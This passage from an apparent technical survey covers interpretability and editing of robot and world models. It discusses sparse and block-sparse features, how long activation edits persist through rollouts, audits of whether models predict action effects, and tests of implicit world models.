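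An earlier approach needs neither SAEs nor the data to train them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) used the fact that a VLA model starts out as a language model. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, and projecting that vector onto the vocabulary shows which words it makes more likely. They grouped neurons associated with words like "fast" or "slow" and held each group at a constant activation while OpenVLA ran on ten simulated tasks. The robot's hand moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones. Since both edits override neurons in the same way, general disruption is unlikely to explain the difference. The method can find only concepts that have words, and single neurons may mix several concepts.

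World action models, which predict future frames as well as actions, allow a comparison with pure policies. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, trained SAEs on both kinds and sorted the features into memorised, reactive and predictive. The clearest predictive features came from models that first imagine future frames and then choose actions. One of the measures behind this label is how well a feature's direction $d_i$ matches a later hidden state $y$, at the best of several time steps:

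$$\text{average over active steps of}\;\; \max_{\delta}\; \cos(d_i,\, y_{t+\delta})$$

Because scenes change slowly, a feature can match the next few hidden states without predicting anything. A feature for "the cup is on the left" will do this as long as nobody moves the cup. Until someone makes the simple correction of subtracting the match with the current hidden state, features described as predictive may partly just be persistent.

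### Features with more than one dimension

An SAE feature can vary only in strength along a fixed direction, which suits yes-or-no facts such as a disc's presence on a square. It suits an angle badly. In V-JEPA 2, for example, directions of motion form a ring in the hidden state. Four features, pointing along $+\cos\theta$, $-\cos\theta$, $+\sin\theta$ and $-\sin\theta$, are enough to reach every point on a ring of radius 1. However, the penalty in the training objective then depends on the angle:

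$$\sum_i f_i = |\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$$

Training penalises the sum of the feature activations, which is 1 at 0° on the ring but 1.41 at 45°. An extra feature pointing at 45° would bring the sum back to 1, so training favours cutting the ring into many small arcs. The researcher ends up with a dozen or more features, each active for a narrow range of angles, and has to notice that they belong together.

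A block-sparse featurizer gives each feature several numbers instead of one:

$$\hat h = \sum_j D_j\, z_j$$

Here $z_j$ is a short vector and $D_j$ holds the directions it combines. For each hidden state, only the blocks with the longest $z_j$ stay active. The length of $z_j$ shows how strongly the feature is present, and its orientation can show the angle or position.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares the two designs on the VLA model MolmoAct2, using 52 million activations. In one test, the robot was told to pick up one of two objects, and the researchers tried to redirect it to the other by editing as few features as possible. The table shows how many features they needed and how much of the effect of activation patching the edits reproduced in new scenes. Each block contains three numbers.

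| Where they edited | Blocks needed | Effect reproduced | SAE features needed | Effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word for the object | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image patches | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| The token that produces the action | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The image edit with block features used fewer blocks than the SAE edit used features, but it changed more numbers (about 61, compared with 36) and worked less well. The paper also finds that single blocks predict the robot's state better than single SAE features, because a probe gets three inputs from a block and only one from an SAE feature. Blocks are easier to interpret, since a person has one object to examine instead of several fragments, but the steering results don't show that blocks give better control.

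The paper also traced a feature for recovering from failure to the fine-tuning data. Leaving out fewer than 1.4% of the training tokens removed the behaviour.

### Driving world models

In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied both designs to three models that predict how a traffic scene will develop and how the car should drive. Roads and vehicles extend over many image patches, so the paper's version, spatialBSF, lets each block also contribute to neighbouring patches. The table gives the average share of variance that each method reconstructed in the smaller of two training sets.

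| Method | Hidden states | Changes between consecutive observations |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.593 | 0.330 |
| Ordinary block features | 0.666 | 0.449 |
| spatialBSF | 0.670 | 0.457 |

Each method could use 64 features per patch, but each spatialBSF feature is a block of four numbers, so spatialBSF had 256 numbers per patch compared with the SAE's 64. An SAE with 256 active features would be a fairer comparison. The contribution from neighbouring patches seems to add very little to ordinary blocks.

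The last column matters more for world models. All three methods lose over half of what changes from one observation to the next, which is where information about motion is likely to be. A dictionary can describe the road and the parked cars well but miss a car that is about to pull out.

To name the features, Tao and colleagues used software to label 300 camera images with roads, vehicles, traffic lights and the relations between them. No method was best on all eleven tasks they built from these labels, and the ranking changed with the training data and with how they read the features.

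They also edited blocks in one of the models, SimWAM, and prevented simulated collisions that would have been the car's fault. They did this in two scenes selected from the data used for fitting, so the result shows that such edits can work, but not how reliably. The hidden states came from the models' action prediction, so if the car brakes after an edit, the block affects the driving, but the model's forecast of the traffic may not have changed. Decoding the predicted frames with and without the edit would show whether it did.

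## Whether an internal correction lasts through later predictions

A world model uses each prediction as input to the next, so an edit that corrects one frame may do little for the frames that follow. Suppose an edit improves a score by 10 points, and the model's dynamics then multiply that gain by 0.8 at every step. After eight steps, the gain is only 1.7 points. If the factor were 1.1, the gain would grow to 21.4 points. A test that scores only the edited frame would give the same result in both cases.

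For a small change $\delta_t$ to the model's state, the next step gives approximately

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx J_t\,\delta_t$$

where the matrix $J_t$ describes how the next state responds to each part of the current one. It depends on the situation and the action, so the same edit can fade in one rollout and grow in another. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) reports that some recurrent networks shrink random noise in their hidden states by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. A network that cancels accidental errors this well might cancel a deliberate correction too.

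In language models, *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering briefly at the start, often for a single token, keeps much of the effect of steering throughout. The paper leaves open whether the effect lasts through an internal state or through the text already written. An internal state can carry a change for at least one step. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, researchers changed a model's internal copy of a running value without changing the written one, and the model applied the next operation to the changed value.

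### How *RolloutFaith* tests an edit

*RolloutFaith*, from September 2026, measures how much of an edit to a world model remains after the editing stops. It covers DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM on three tasks. In Crafter, the score is the accuracy of the terrain tiles. In Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, the score is the overlap between the predicted and real outlines. The third task is CoinRun, which replaced Breakout because Breakout's ball was too hard to measure. Its score is the accuracy of platforms and empty space.

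In each trial, the model receives some real frames and predicts four more unaided. The researchers edit its internal state once, while it produces the next frame, and then let it run for eight more steps. A paired run without the edit uses the same actions and random numbers, so any difference between the runs comes from the edit.

Let $q_h$ be the quality of the prediction $h$ steps after the edit, on a scale from 0 to 100. The two measures are

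$$\text{immediate gain} = q_0^{\text{edited}} - q_0^{\text{unedited}}$$

$$\text{sustained gain} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{h=1}^{8}\left(q_h^{\text{edited}} - q_h^{\text{unedited}}\right)$$

In one STORM rollout of CoinRun, an edit immediately raised terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%, a gain of 24.2 points. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it, a gain of 8.7 points. The gain averaged 14.7 points over all eight steps. Accuracy fell by 26 points in the edited rollout and 11 in the unedited one, so only about 60% of the edited rollout's fall came from the edit's effect fading.

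The researchers chose this example because it shows a clear repair followed by a decline. The average gains for the same model, task and edit were much smaller, with an immediate gain of 6.2 points and a sustained gain of 3.4 points.

### Patching in the real observation

That edit was a form of activation patching. DreamerV3 and STORM represent each frame with a few dozen discrete variables, which they sample from predicted probabilities. The researchers replaced the logits for those probabilities with the logits the model computes from the real frame. In DIAMOND, they replaced the output of a late layer with its output from a run on real recent frames. This patch can't be used in a real forecast because it requires the observations the model is supposed to predict, but it shows how much a correction at that point in the model can achieve.

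The table gives average gains in percentage points. The last column shows the best of ten "fitted" editors, which had to infer the correction. The three tasks use different scores, so gains are comparable only within a task.

| Model and task | Patch, immediate | Patch, sustained | Best fitted editor, sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
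| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

The patch helped over the following eight steps in all nine combinations, and it beat the best fitted editor in eight of them. In five combinations, its average gain shrank steadily as the researchers included more steps. On Cartpole with DIAMOND, the average gain grew from 6.0 points at the edit to 12.7 eight steps later. A gain may grow only because the unedited rollout is getting worse faster than the edited one.

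The patch isn't limited to one concept, so its success doesn't show that correcting only the pole's angle, for example, would last. Some of the benefit may not depend on the patch having the right content. When the researchers patched DreamerV3 on Crafter with states from images eight steps out of date, the edited frame got worse, but a third of the sustained gain remained.

### Why the fitted editors gained so little

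The fitted editors converted a description of what the current frame should show into a change to the hidden state. Two of them used linear probes in reverse. Others added average differences, predicted the correction by regression or with a small neural network, or moved along paths between recorded hidden states. Another, LoReFT, used gradient descent to learn a few directions and how far to move the hidden state along each.

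Most gained less than half a point, and many of these gains were too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers chose each editor's settings on validation data, and 68 of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task then did worse on the test data. In 25 of the 90, a gain became a loss.

An editor with no real effect would switch from gain to loss about half the time, but only 25 of 90 did, which suggests that some of what the editors learned did transfer. Several of the losses were only a few hundredths of a point. Each editor had only 15 to 36 training events and 6 to 25 validation events, so picking the settings that did best on validation was bound to inflate the validation scores. The results show what these methods can do with very little data, and more data might change them a lot.

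To test whether the edits were too small or pointed the wrong way, the researchers also rescaled the patch to the length of each editor's change. On Crafter with DIAMOND, LoReFT gained 0.2 points, the patch rescaled to LoReFT's length gained 0.5, and the full patch gained 10.8, so LoReFT's edits were mainly too small. On Cartpole with STORM, LoReFT gained 0.6 points and a patch of the same length gained 10.0, so LoReFT's edits pointed the wrong way.

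LoReFT clearly beat the patch only on Cartpole with DreamerV3. It gained the same 3.22 points there whether the researchers requested a correction or no change to the predicted frame. It had apparently learned to fix a regular error in the model's predictions and hardly used the request. That makes the rollouts more accurate, but it isn't evidence that anyone can write a chosen pole position into the model.

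### What carries a correction forward

To find out where the model stores a correction after the edit, the researchers waited one step, reset only one component of the model's state to its value in the unedited run, and measured how much of the gain remained over steps 9 to 24. As expected, resetting the whole state reproduced the unedited rollout exactly.

The table shows the results for the patch on Cartpole, in percentage points. The "latest prediction" is the newest generated frame in DIAMOND and the sampled description of the frame in DreamerV3 and STORM. The "memory" is DIAMOND's three earlier frames, DreamerV3's recurrent state, or the history in STORM's transformer cache.

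| Model | Gain with no reset | After resetting the latest prediction | After resetting the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 12.88 | −1.20 | 11.97 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| STORM | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |

In DIAMOND, the newest frame carries the correction. The model passes only frames from one prediction to the next, so once a corrected frame has influenced the next one, the older frames have little effect on later predictions.

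DreamerV3 carries an internal correction forward in its recurrent state. The correction changes a sampled description, which feeds into the recurrent state at the next step, and the model then samples each new description from that state. Resetting one description therefore has little effect, because the recurrent state still contains the correction and can produce another corrected one.

STORM uses both routes. Resetting either the latest prediction or the cache removed about half of the gain, and the two losses add up to slightly more than the whole gain. But a reset also mixes edited and unedited parts in a way the model would never produce on its own, and this mismatch could itself do damage. To check this, the researchers repeated the resets after random edits of the same length. On Cartpole, the real correction lost 3.6 points more than the random edit when the latest prediction was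 reset, and 2.8 points more when the cache was reset. On Crafter, the differences were too uncertain to rule out zero, and nobody ran this control on CoinRun, so the evidence for two routes is solid only on Cartpole.

The cache may also help explain why corrections fade in STORM. The patch changed the current description but not the cached history, so the transformer kept attending to a past that didn't match the correction.

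### Four directions in a small recurrent model

A correction can last much longer when the editor has plenty of examples and the environment is simple. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (August 2026), Yang Liu and Yuming Chen studied a world model of two discs bouncing around a box. The model is a small recurrent network with a hidden state of 192 numbers. It receives the discs' positions and velocities directly, rather than extracting them from images.

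They ran the model on 1,024 pairs of histories that were identical until one disc's velocity changed along one axis. The difference between the two hidden states shows how the model itself registers such a change. From these differences, they extracted a few main directions, which they call a low-rank carrier, and fitted a formula for how far to push along each one. The edit is

$$h' = h + U c$$

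where the columns of $U$ are the directions and $c$ holds the amounts, which the formula computes from the discs' current state and the requested change in velocity. After one edit, the model ran for 12 steps without help.

Editing one or two directions wasn't enough, but editing four was. Liu and Chen then tested the method, without changing it, on three newly trained networks. A network passed if at least 80% of its rollouts met the accuracy criteria, both in scenes without collisions and in scenes where the edit affected what happened after a collision. Two networks passed. In the third, 97% of rollouts met the criteria in the collision scenes, but only 71% did in the others. Random edits of the same magnitude never passed.

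The same four directions also worked for velocity changes along both axes at once, although the formula had been fitted only to single-axis changes. About 90% of those rollouts succeeded, compared with 97% when the model received the changed velocity as an ordinary observation.

Edits to position failed. The edited rollouts met the basic accuracy criteria in all three networks tested, but so did control rollouts with a random push or no edit. The requested shifts were at most 0.2 units in a box about 10 units wide, so a rollout could score well even if the edit had no effect.

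In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) tracked the velocity correction after it entered the hidden state. One step later, only 1% to 14% of it, measured by squared length, still lay along the original four directions. They then used the matrices $J_t$ to calculate where the model's dynamics would carry those directions. The moved directions captured 87% to 97% of the correction after one step and 88% to 98% after twelve. Restarting the model from the correction that these matrices predicted kept most of the original edit's benefit. Chen and Liu found the same pattern in an LSTM, another kind of recurrent network, using six directions.

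A single probe applied throughout a rollout can therefore miss the correction. Its reading may return to normal one step after the edit, even though the edit still affects the predictions.

The carrier method, one of ten editors in *RolloutFaith*, had little effect there. Its best sustained gain was 1.1 points, on Cartpole with DreamerV3, and the gain stayed below 0.4 in the other eight combinations. The method had 15 to 36 training events instead of 1,024 pairs, and had to use descriptions of images instead of exact positions and velocities. Liu and Chen had also trained their network on pairs with changed velocities, which may have made it unusually easy to edit. Their result shows that one small edit can redirect a whole rollout, but we can't yet conclude much from it about large models that predict video.

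### Training editors on later frames

LoReFT learns by reducing the error in the edited frame, although the goal is to improve the frames that come after it. The *RolloutFaith* researchers therefore trained a second version, Delayed LoReFT, on the average error of the next four frames:

$$\mathcal L = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \lVert \hat o_{t+k} - o_{t+k} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat o$ is a predicted frame and $o$ the real one. The world model stays frozen, and only the editor learns.

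Delayed LoReFT had a higher immediate gain than the original in three of the nine combinations, a higher sustained gain in five, and a higher gain over steps 17 to 24 in six. The researchers see a trend in favour of training on later outcomes, but five or six out of nine is about what chance would give. Some of the improvements are also hard to count as successes. On Crafter with STORM, the sustained effect rose from −1.07 to −0.60, so the new editor still did harm.

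Delayed LoReFT brought the clearest improvement on Cartpole with DIAMOND, where it raised the sustained gain from 0.32 to 3.24 points. As with LoReFT's earlier win, the gain was the same when the editor was asked to make no change, so it had probably also learned a general repair. On CoinRun with the same model, Delayed LoReFT made the edited frame 8.7 points worse and turned a sustained gain of 0.39 points into a loss of 1.17. Training on later frames makes sense because it matches the training goal to the test, but these results support it in only one or two settings.

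### What follows for editing with probes

The two probe-based editors were weak and inconsistent. The first calculates the smallest change that would move the probes' readings to the target, and its sustained gain was clearly above zero in one of the nine combinations. The second scales the probes' directions to equal length and adds them, and its sustained gain was clearly above zero in five. On Crafter with DIAMOND, however, it gained 4.6 points on validation data but lost 1.1 on test data.

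The other fitted editors were no better overall, and a probe-based editor was the best of the ten in four combinations. The probes' larger gains also depended on what the researchers requested. On Crafter with STORM, the sustained gain fell from 2.1 points to 0.3 when they requested no change. An editor that writes in the requested content should show this kind of drop, but LoReFT's two largest gains fail this check.

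Poor probes could explain some of the weakness. For Crafter, the researchers fitted probes for 1,197 values from only 15 events, with a small ridge penalty. Emneby and colleagues made edits far more accurate by using a stronger penalty, so that would be worth trying.

Better probes won't always make an internal correction work. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) fitted their probes to about 1.2 million examples. One of their transformers predicts the view of two moving discs as a row of 128 pixels. A linear probe recovered the discs' positions and velocities with an R² of 0.87. But when the researchers changed the hidden state so that the probe's output exactly matched a new position for one disc, the predicted view hardly shifted towards that position.

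They also trained a small network to compute a hidden state directly from the discs' positions and velocities. The table compares the two methods on a scale where −1 means the prediction matches the unedited world and 1 means it matches the edited one.

| Model | Editing through a linear probe | Computing the hidden state directly |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Moving discs | −0.10 | 0.59 |

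The disc model's hidden state could therefore support the change, but editing along the probe's directions couldn't produce it. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that this model never encodes a definite position for each disc. It seems to shift its recent views and gradually construct the next one, and the direct method works by inserting a partly constructed view. To encourage the model to encode positions, they trained a version with eight pixels whose viewpoint changed unpredictably from frame to frame. This version had to compute its hidden state before it received any information about the next viewpoint. The score for editing through the probe rose from 0.21 to 0.55.

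These scores cover a single prediction, but Brodjian and colleagues also report that an edit can persist through a rollout if they rewrite the model's history to match. STORM would be a good model for testing this on a game, by correcting the current description alone, the cached history alone, or both, and comparing how well the gains last. If corrections fade because they don't match the history, changing both should make them last longer.

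## Representing a state and predicting how actions change it

A world model can encode the current state accurately and still mispredict how an action will change it. Suppose a probe recovers the paddle's position in *Breakout* perfectly from a model's hidden state, but the model predicts the same next position whether the player presses left or right. A planner couldn't use that model to choose between the two buttons. Testing whether an edit to the hidden state lasts through a rollout wouldn't reveal the fault, because the edited and unedited runs take the same actions.

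To find the fault, a researcher has to compare two actions from the same state. If $c^{a}$ is a concept's value after action $a$ and $c^{a'}$ is its value after an alternative, the effect of choosing $a$ is

$$\Delta c = c^{a} - c^{a'}$$

A model can predict outcomes well but the effects of actions badly, because an effect is the difference between two outcomes, and everything they share cancels out. Suppose a runner's speed after five steps has a standard deviation of 3 m/s, mostly because its starting speed varies, and a nudge to one motor adds or subtracts 0.1 m/s. A model that ignores the nudge could still predict the speed with an R² of 0.999, but its R² for the effect would be zero.

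### An audit with three gates

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tests the two abilities separately with a "capture-gated" audit. It has three gates:

1. A probe can read the concept from the hidden states of real frames.
2. The experimenter takes the action in the simulator and encodes the frames that follow. The same probe can read the action's real effect from them.
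3. The model predicts the result of the same action without new frames, and the effect that the probe reads from this prediction matches the real one.

If a model fails either of the first two gates, the audit is inconclusive about its predictions, because a bad score at the third gate could result from a flaw in the probe.

The main experiment used Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and three checkpoints (saved versions) of LeWorldModel. The concept tested was the torso's speed after five steps. Vakalis used 48 groups of trials to fix the probe and the pass marks, then scored each checkpoint on 96 new groups, each with three starting states and six changes to the motor commands. The table gives R².

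| Checkpoint | Current speed | Real effect | Imagined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.605 | 0.127 | −5.65 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.191 | −3.36 |
| 3 | 0.579 | 0.198 | −6.33 |

All three checkpoints passed the first two tests but failed the third badly. Their predictions of the motor commands' effects were less accurate than assuming the commands had no effect. The typical error in the predicted effects was 2.1 to 2.7 times the spread of the real effects.

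The pass at the second gate was narrow. The probe's R² was between 0.13 and 0.20, which means its typical error on real effects was about 90% of their spread. Even a model with perfect dynamics would therefore have scored no higher than 0.20. That limit still leaves a gap of more than three points unexplained.

The probe may account for some of the error in speed. It was trained on embeddings of real frames, and predicted embeddings may differ from these in directions where real embeddings hardly vary. Emneby and colleagues found that a probe can have large weights in such directions, which would turn a small prediction error into a large error in speed. Vakalis accepts that a different decoder might still recover the speed. Training a second probe on the predicted embeddings, with the real speeds as labels, would help check this.

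### Mostly right, but wrong where it matters

The change the model predicted in the whole embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 with the real change, so the prediction still reflected the action. But the part of the predicted change that the speed probe reads was nearly unrelated to the real effect, and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

An example with two numbers shows how both can be true. Let the real change be $(10, 1)$ and the predicted change $(10, -2)$, and suppose the task depends only on the second number. The cosine similarity is

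$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 1 \times (-2)}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{104}} \approx 0.96$$

which looks excellent, but the predicted effect on the task is reversed and doubled. A planner would choose the action that makes things worse.

In Cheetah the imagined effects were unrelated to the real ones on average, not consistently reversed. If predicted effects are unrelated to the real ones and $g$ times as large, their squared errors add up to $1 + g^2$ times the variance of the real effects, which gives

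$$R^2 = 1 - (1 + g^2) = -g^2$$

For $g$ between 1.7 and 2.6, this is between −2.9 and −6.8, which covers all three measured scores. The scores are therefore negative because the predictions are too large. Shrinking the predictions would raise R² to zero, but they would still contain almost no information about which action is better.

Measures of overall prediction quality can completely miss a failure to predict the effects of actions. In a separate comparison on Cheetah, Vakalis decoded several task variables from the models' predictions and compared them with the real outcomes. LeWorldModel's error was less than half that of TD-MPC2, a world model that also learns to predict rewards (0.38 against 0.84). The same kind of model that failed on effects did well here, probably because outcomes depend heavily on the starting state, which LeWorldModel encodes fairly well.

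### How far the result extends

Vakalis repeated the audit on PreJEPA, whose predictor works on frozen DINOv2 features, and on a second task, Finger Spin, in which a simulated finger spins a hinged object.

| Task and model | Real effect, R² | Imagined effect, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, three LeWorldModels | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, five PreJEPA models | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
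| Finger Spin, three LeWorldModels | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

None of the PreJEPA models showed the severe failure, but they hardly did better than predicting no effect. Their predicted effects were too close to zero rather than too large. On Finger Spin, one training run failed severely and two kept some useful signal. Finger Spin is in some ways the better evidence, because the probe could read most of the real effect there, and all three models still fell well short of it.

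The audit's result also depends on the starting states. On another set of starting states in Cheetah, LeWorldModel failed the second gate under a trained policy's actions, so the audit could not assess its predictions. Vakalis tested only one concept and one time span per task, and didn't test whether a failed audit leads to worse planning.

The nearest evidence on that point comes from five published sizes of TD-MPC2. Their returns on Cheetah fell as the error in their predicted task variables rose, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Their reward prediction errors were all small and nearly the same. The largest model had some of the best reward predictions but the worst task-variable predictions, and its return collapsed. This is suggestive, but 5 of the 120 possible orderings of five models would give a correlation at least that negative. The models also share a training recipe, so they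 aren't independent cases.

A model's own uncertainty is not a reliable sign of how wrong its predictions are. When the five PreJEPA models disagreed more, their errors tended to be larger under actions from a trained policy (a rank correlation of 0.68), but not under random actions (0.03). For a planner that samples random action sequences, as LeWorldModel's does, a reliable sign of error matters most under random actions.

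### Why recorded play can hide an action's effect

Recordings show what happened after the player's action, but not what another action would have done from the same moment. Suppose an object at position $s$ moves to $y = s + a$, and the player always pushes it halfway back to the centre, so $a = -0.5s$. Every recording satisfies $y = 0.5s$. A model that ignores the action and predicts $0.5s$ fits the recordings perfectly, and so does one that predicts $2s + 3a$. If a planner evaluates $a = 5$ from $s = 10$, the first model predicts 5 and the second predicts 35, but the object would move to 15.

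Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, prove a general version for responses that are roughly linear. The information that $N$ recorded steps carry about a direction of action $w$ is proportional to

$$N\, w^\top \Sigma_a\, w$$

where $\Sigma_a$ measures how much the player's actions vary within a given state. If they never vary in direction $w$, the product is zero however large $N$ is.

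Their remedy, Fork-JEPA, adds a small number of "forks" to LeWorldModel's training. The simulator returns to a recorded state and runs both the recorded action and an alternative. The extra loss compares the predicted difference between the two embeddings with the measured one:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{fork}} = \lVert (\hat h^{a} - \hat h^{a'}) - (h^{a} - h^{a'}) \rVert^2$$

Without forks, the predicted effects of actions in Two-Room, Push-T and OGBench-Cube were no better than a constant guess. Forks made these effects readable and raised planning success by up to 14%. In a world whose response to actions changes between hidden zones, adding 1,024 forks helped more than adding 1.2 million steps of ordinary recordings.

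LeWorldModel reaches most of its goals on these tasks, which is odd if its predicted effects are no better than a guess. The mismatch may arise because the forks sample changes in every direction of action, including many that the recorded players never tried, while the planner can succeed with familiar ones.

Training on forks adds both new data and a new loss, so either could explain the gain. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) separated the two by training a control model on both branches of every pair as ordinary examples, without comparing them. Relative to this control, training on the difference between branches lowered LeWorldModel's error in predicted embedding effects by 28.4% and its error in physical effects by 13.5%, so the comparison itself helps. The ordinary loss gives little weight to a small effect when errors in the shared part of the outcome are much larger. Training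 from scratch on the difference made ordinary predictions less accurate, but fine-tuning an existing model on it did not.

Some world models do seem to learn useful effects from recordings alone. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) considers cases with a hidden disturbance, such as a current that pushes a boat, and predicts what a different action would have led to under the same disturbance. The method takes the observed outcome and adds the model's predicted difference between the two actions:

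$$\hat y^{a'} = y^{a} + \big(f(s, a') - f(s, a)\big)$$

On four simulators, this raised R² from 38–46% to 86–96% without retraining. Part of the gain doesn't depend on the model, because the observed outcome already contains the disturbance. But R² would not have risen this much with differences as wrong as those Vakalis found in Cheetah.

### Same place, same future

Researchers can also test for a coherent state using only a model's outputs. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a street map or a board game. They first show that counting legal next moves is a weak test. In a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where play continues until the board is full, columns are rarely full. A model that picks a column at random,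 with no information about the board, therefore makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

Their two tests compare longer continuations:

- Compression takes two sequences that lead to the same state, and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both.
- Distinction takes two sequences that lead to different states, and checks that the model allows the right continuations after one and rejects them after the other.

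The transformers were trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. In the table, precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
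| Shortest paths with noise | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models have excellent scores in the first two columns, but they differed in how well they handled detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

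Beckmann and colleagues, who found a faithful street map inside the random-walk model, dispute what its compression score of 0.50 means. They checked 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in each pair ending at the same intersection. The model's hidden states identified that intersection correctly in every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test. When they lengthened the continuations by moving the destination farther away, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but the model still located the shared intersection almost every time.

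The model therefore fails later, while tracking its position along an unusual route. The signal for the current intersection weakens when a ride has been long and the goal is still far away. This combination makes up 0.1% of training positions but 5.4% of positions in the harder test. Signals for similar intersections then interfere with each other. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691.

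The scoring rule also makes longer continuations more likely to fail, because a continuation counts as allowed only if the model gives every turn a probability above 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes such thresholds as sensitive and proposes a test without them, but it agrees that probes can wrongly suggest a sound world model.

Beckmann and colleagues make a convincing case about the random-walk model, but their measurements support the original verdict on the other two models. They could reliably identify 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk model but only 12.7% in the shortest-path model. The compression test detected a real fault even in the random-walk model, though the fault was not in its map.

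### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model has learned by retraining it briefly on new tasks. Unlike the probes discussed so far, its "inductive-bias probe" fine-tunes the whole model, using many small datasets whose labels depend only on the true state. If the model has learned that state, it should give the same answer for two inputs in the same state, and usually different answers for inputs in different states.

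In their main experiment, a transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict planets' positions from 10 million simulated sequences. It predicted them with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which should equal

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

and used software to find the formula that best described its answers. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

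*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn et al., 2026) traces much of this failure to how the model received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own learned vector, without indicating which bins were neighbours. A linear probe on those vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, which means a typical error of 37% of their standard deviation. Later layers could have improved these estimates, but computing $1/r^2$ from such inaccurate positions would be hard.

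Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. They found that a model with a long context fitted an ellipse to the planet's past positions and extended the curve, much as Kepler did, while a model with a short context learned to represent Newton's forces.

The physics explains why. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

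$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + \ddot r_t\, \Delta t^2$$

where $\ddot r_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A model with only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration. A model with a hundred positions can fit the curve and never needs a force.

The Newtonian model and the ellipse-fitting model both predict a planet's undisturbed orbit. If a rocket pushed the planet, the Newtonian model could add the push to the acceleration and predict the new orbit, but the ellipse-fitting model would need to observe part of that orbit before it could predict the rest. A model that accurately predicts familiar paths therefore may not be able to predict the effects of an action.

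The Othello results are harder to interpret. On new tasks, a transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70 for giving the same answer in the same state, no better than one without pretraining (0.71), and it scored lower at separating different states (0.62 against 0.84). When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the board, the predicted boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true boards. They conclude that the models recover "enough of" the board to find legal moves. But their models' top predictions were legal only about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the original Othello-GPT. Fine-tuning might also fail to use a board present in the hidden states.

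### Does a partial model count?

Several researchers would accept these results and still say that the networks have world models. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition leaves out the effects of actions, so Othello-GPT meets it even if fine-tuning does not make use of the model's representation of the board.

Work on planning has a more demanding version of the argument, called value equivalence, which Vakalis traces to Christopher Grimm and others. It holds that a model needs to be right only about what affects the value of the plans under consideration. A model for playing *Pong* can ignore the background colour, so mispredicting it is not a fault. This is a good reason to choose which concepts to audit with the task in mind.

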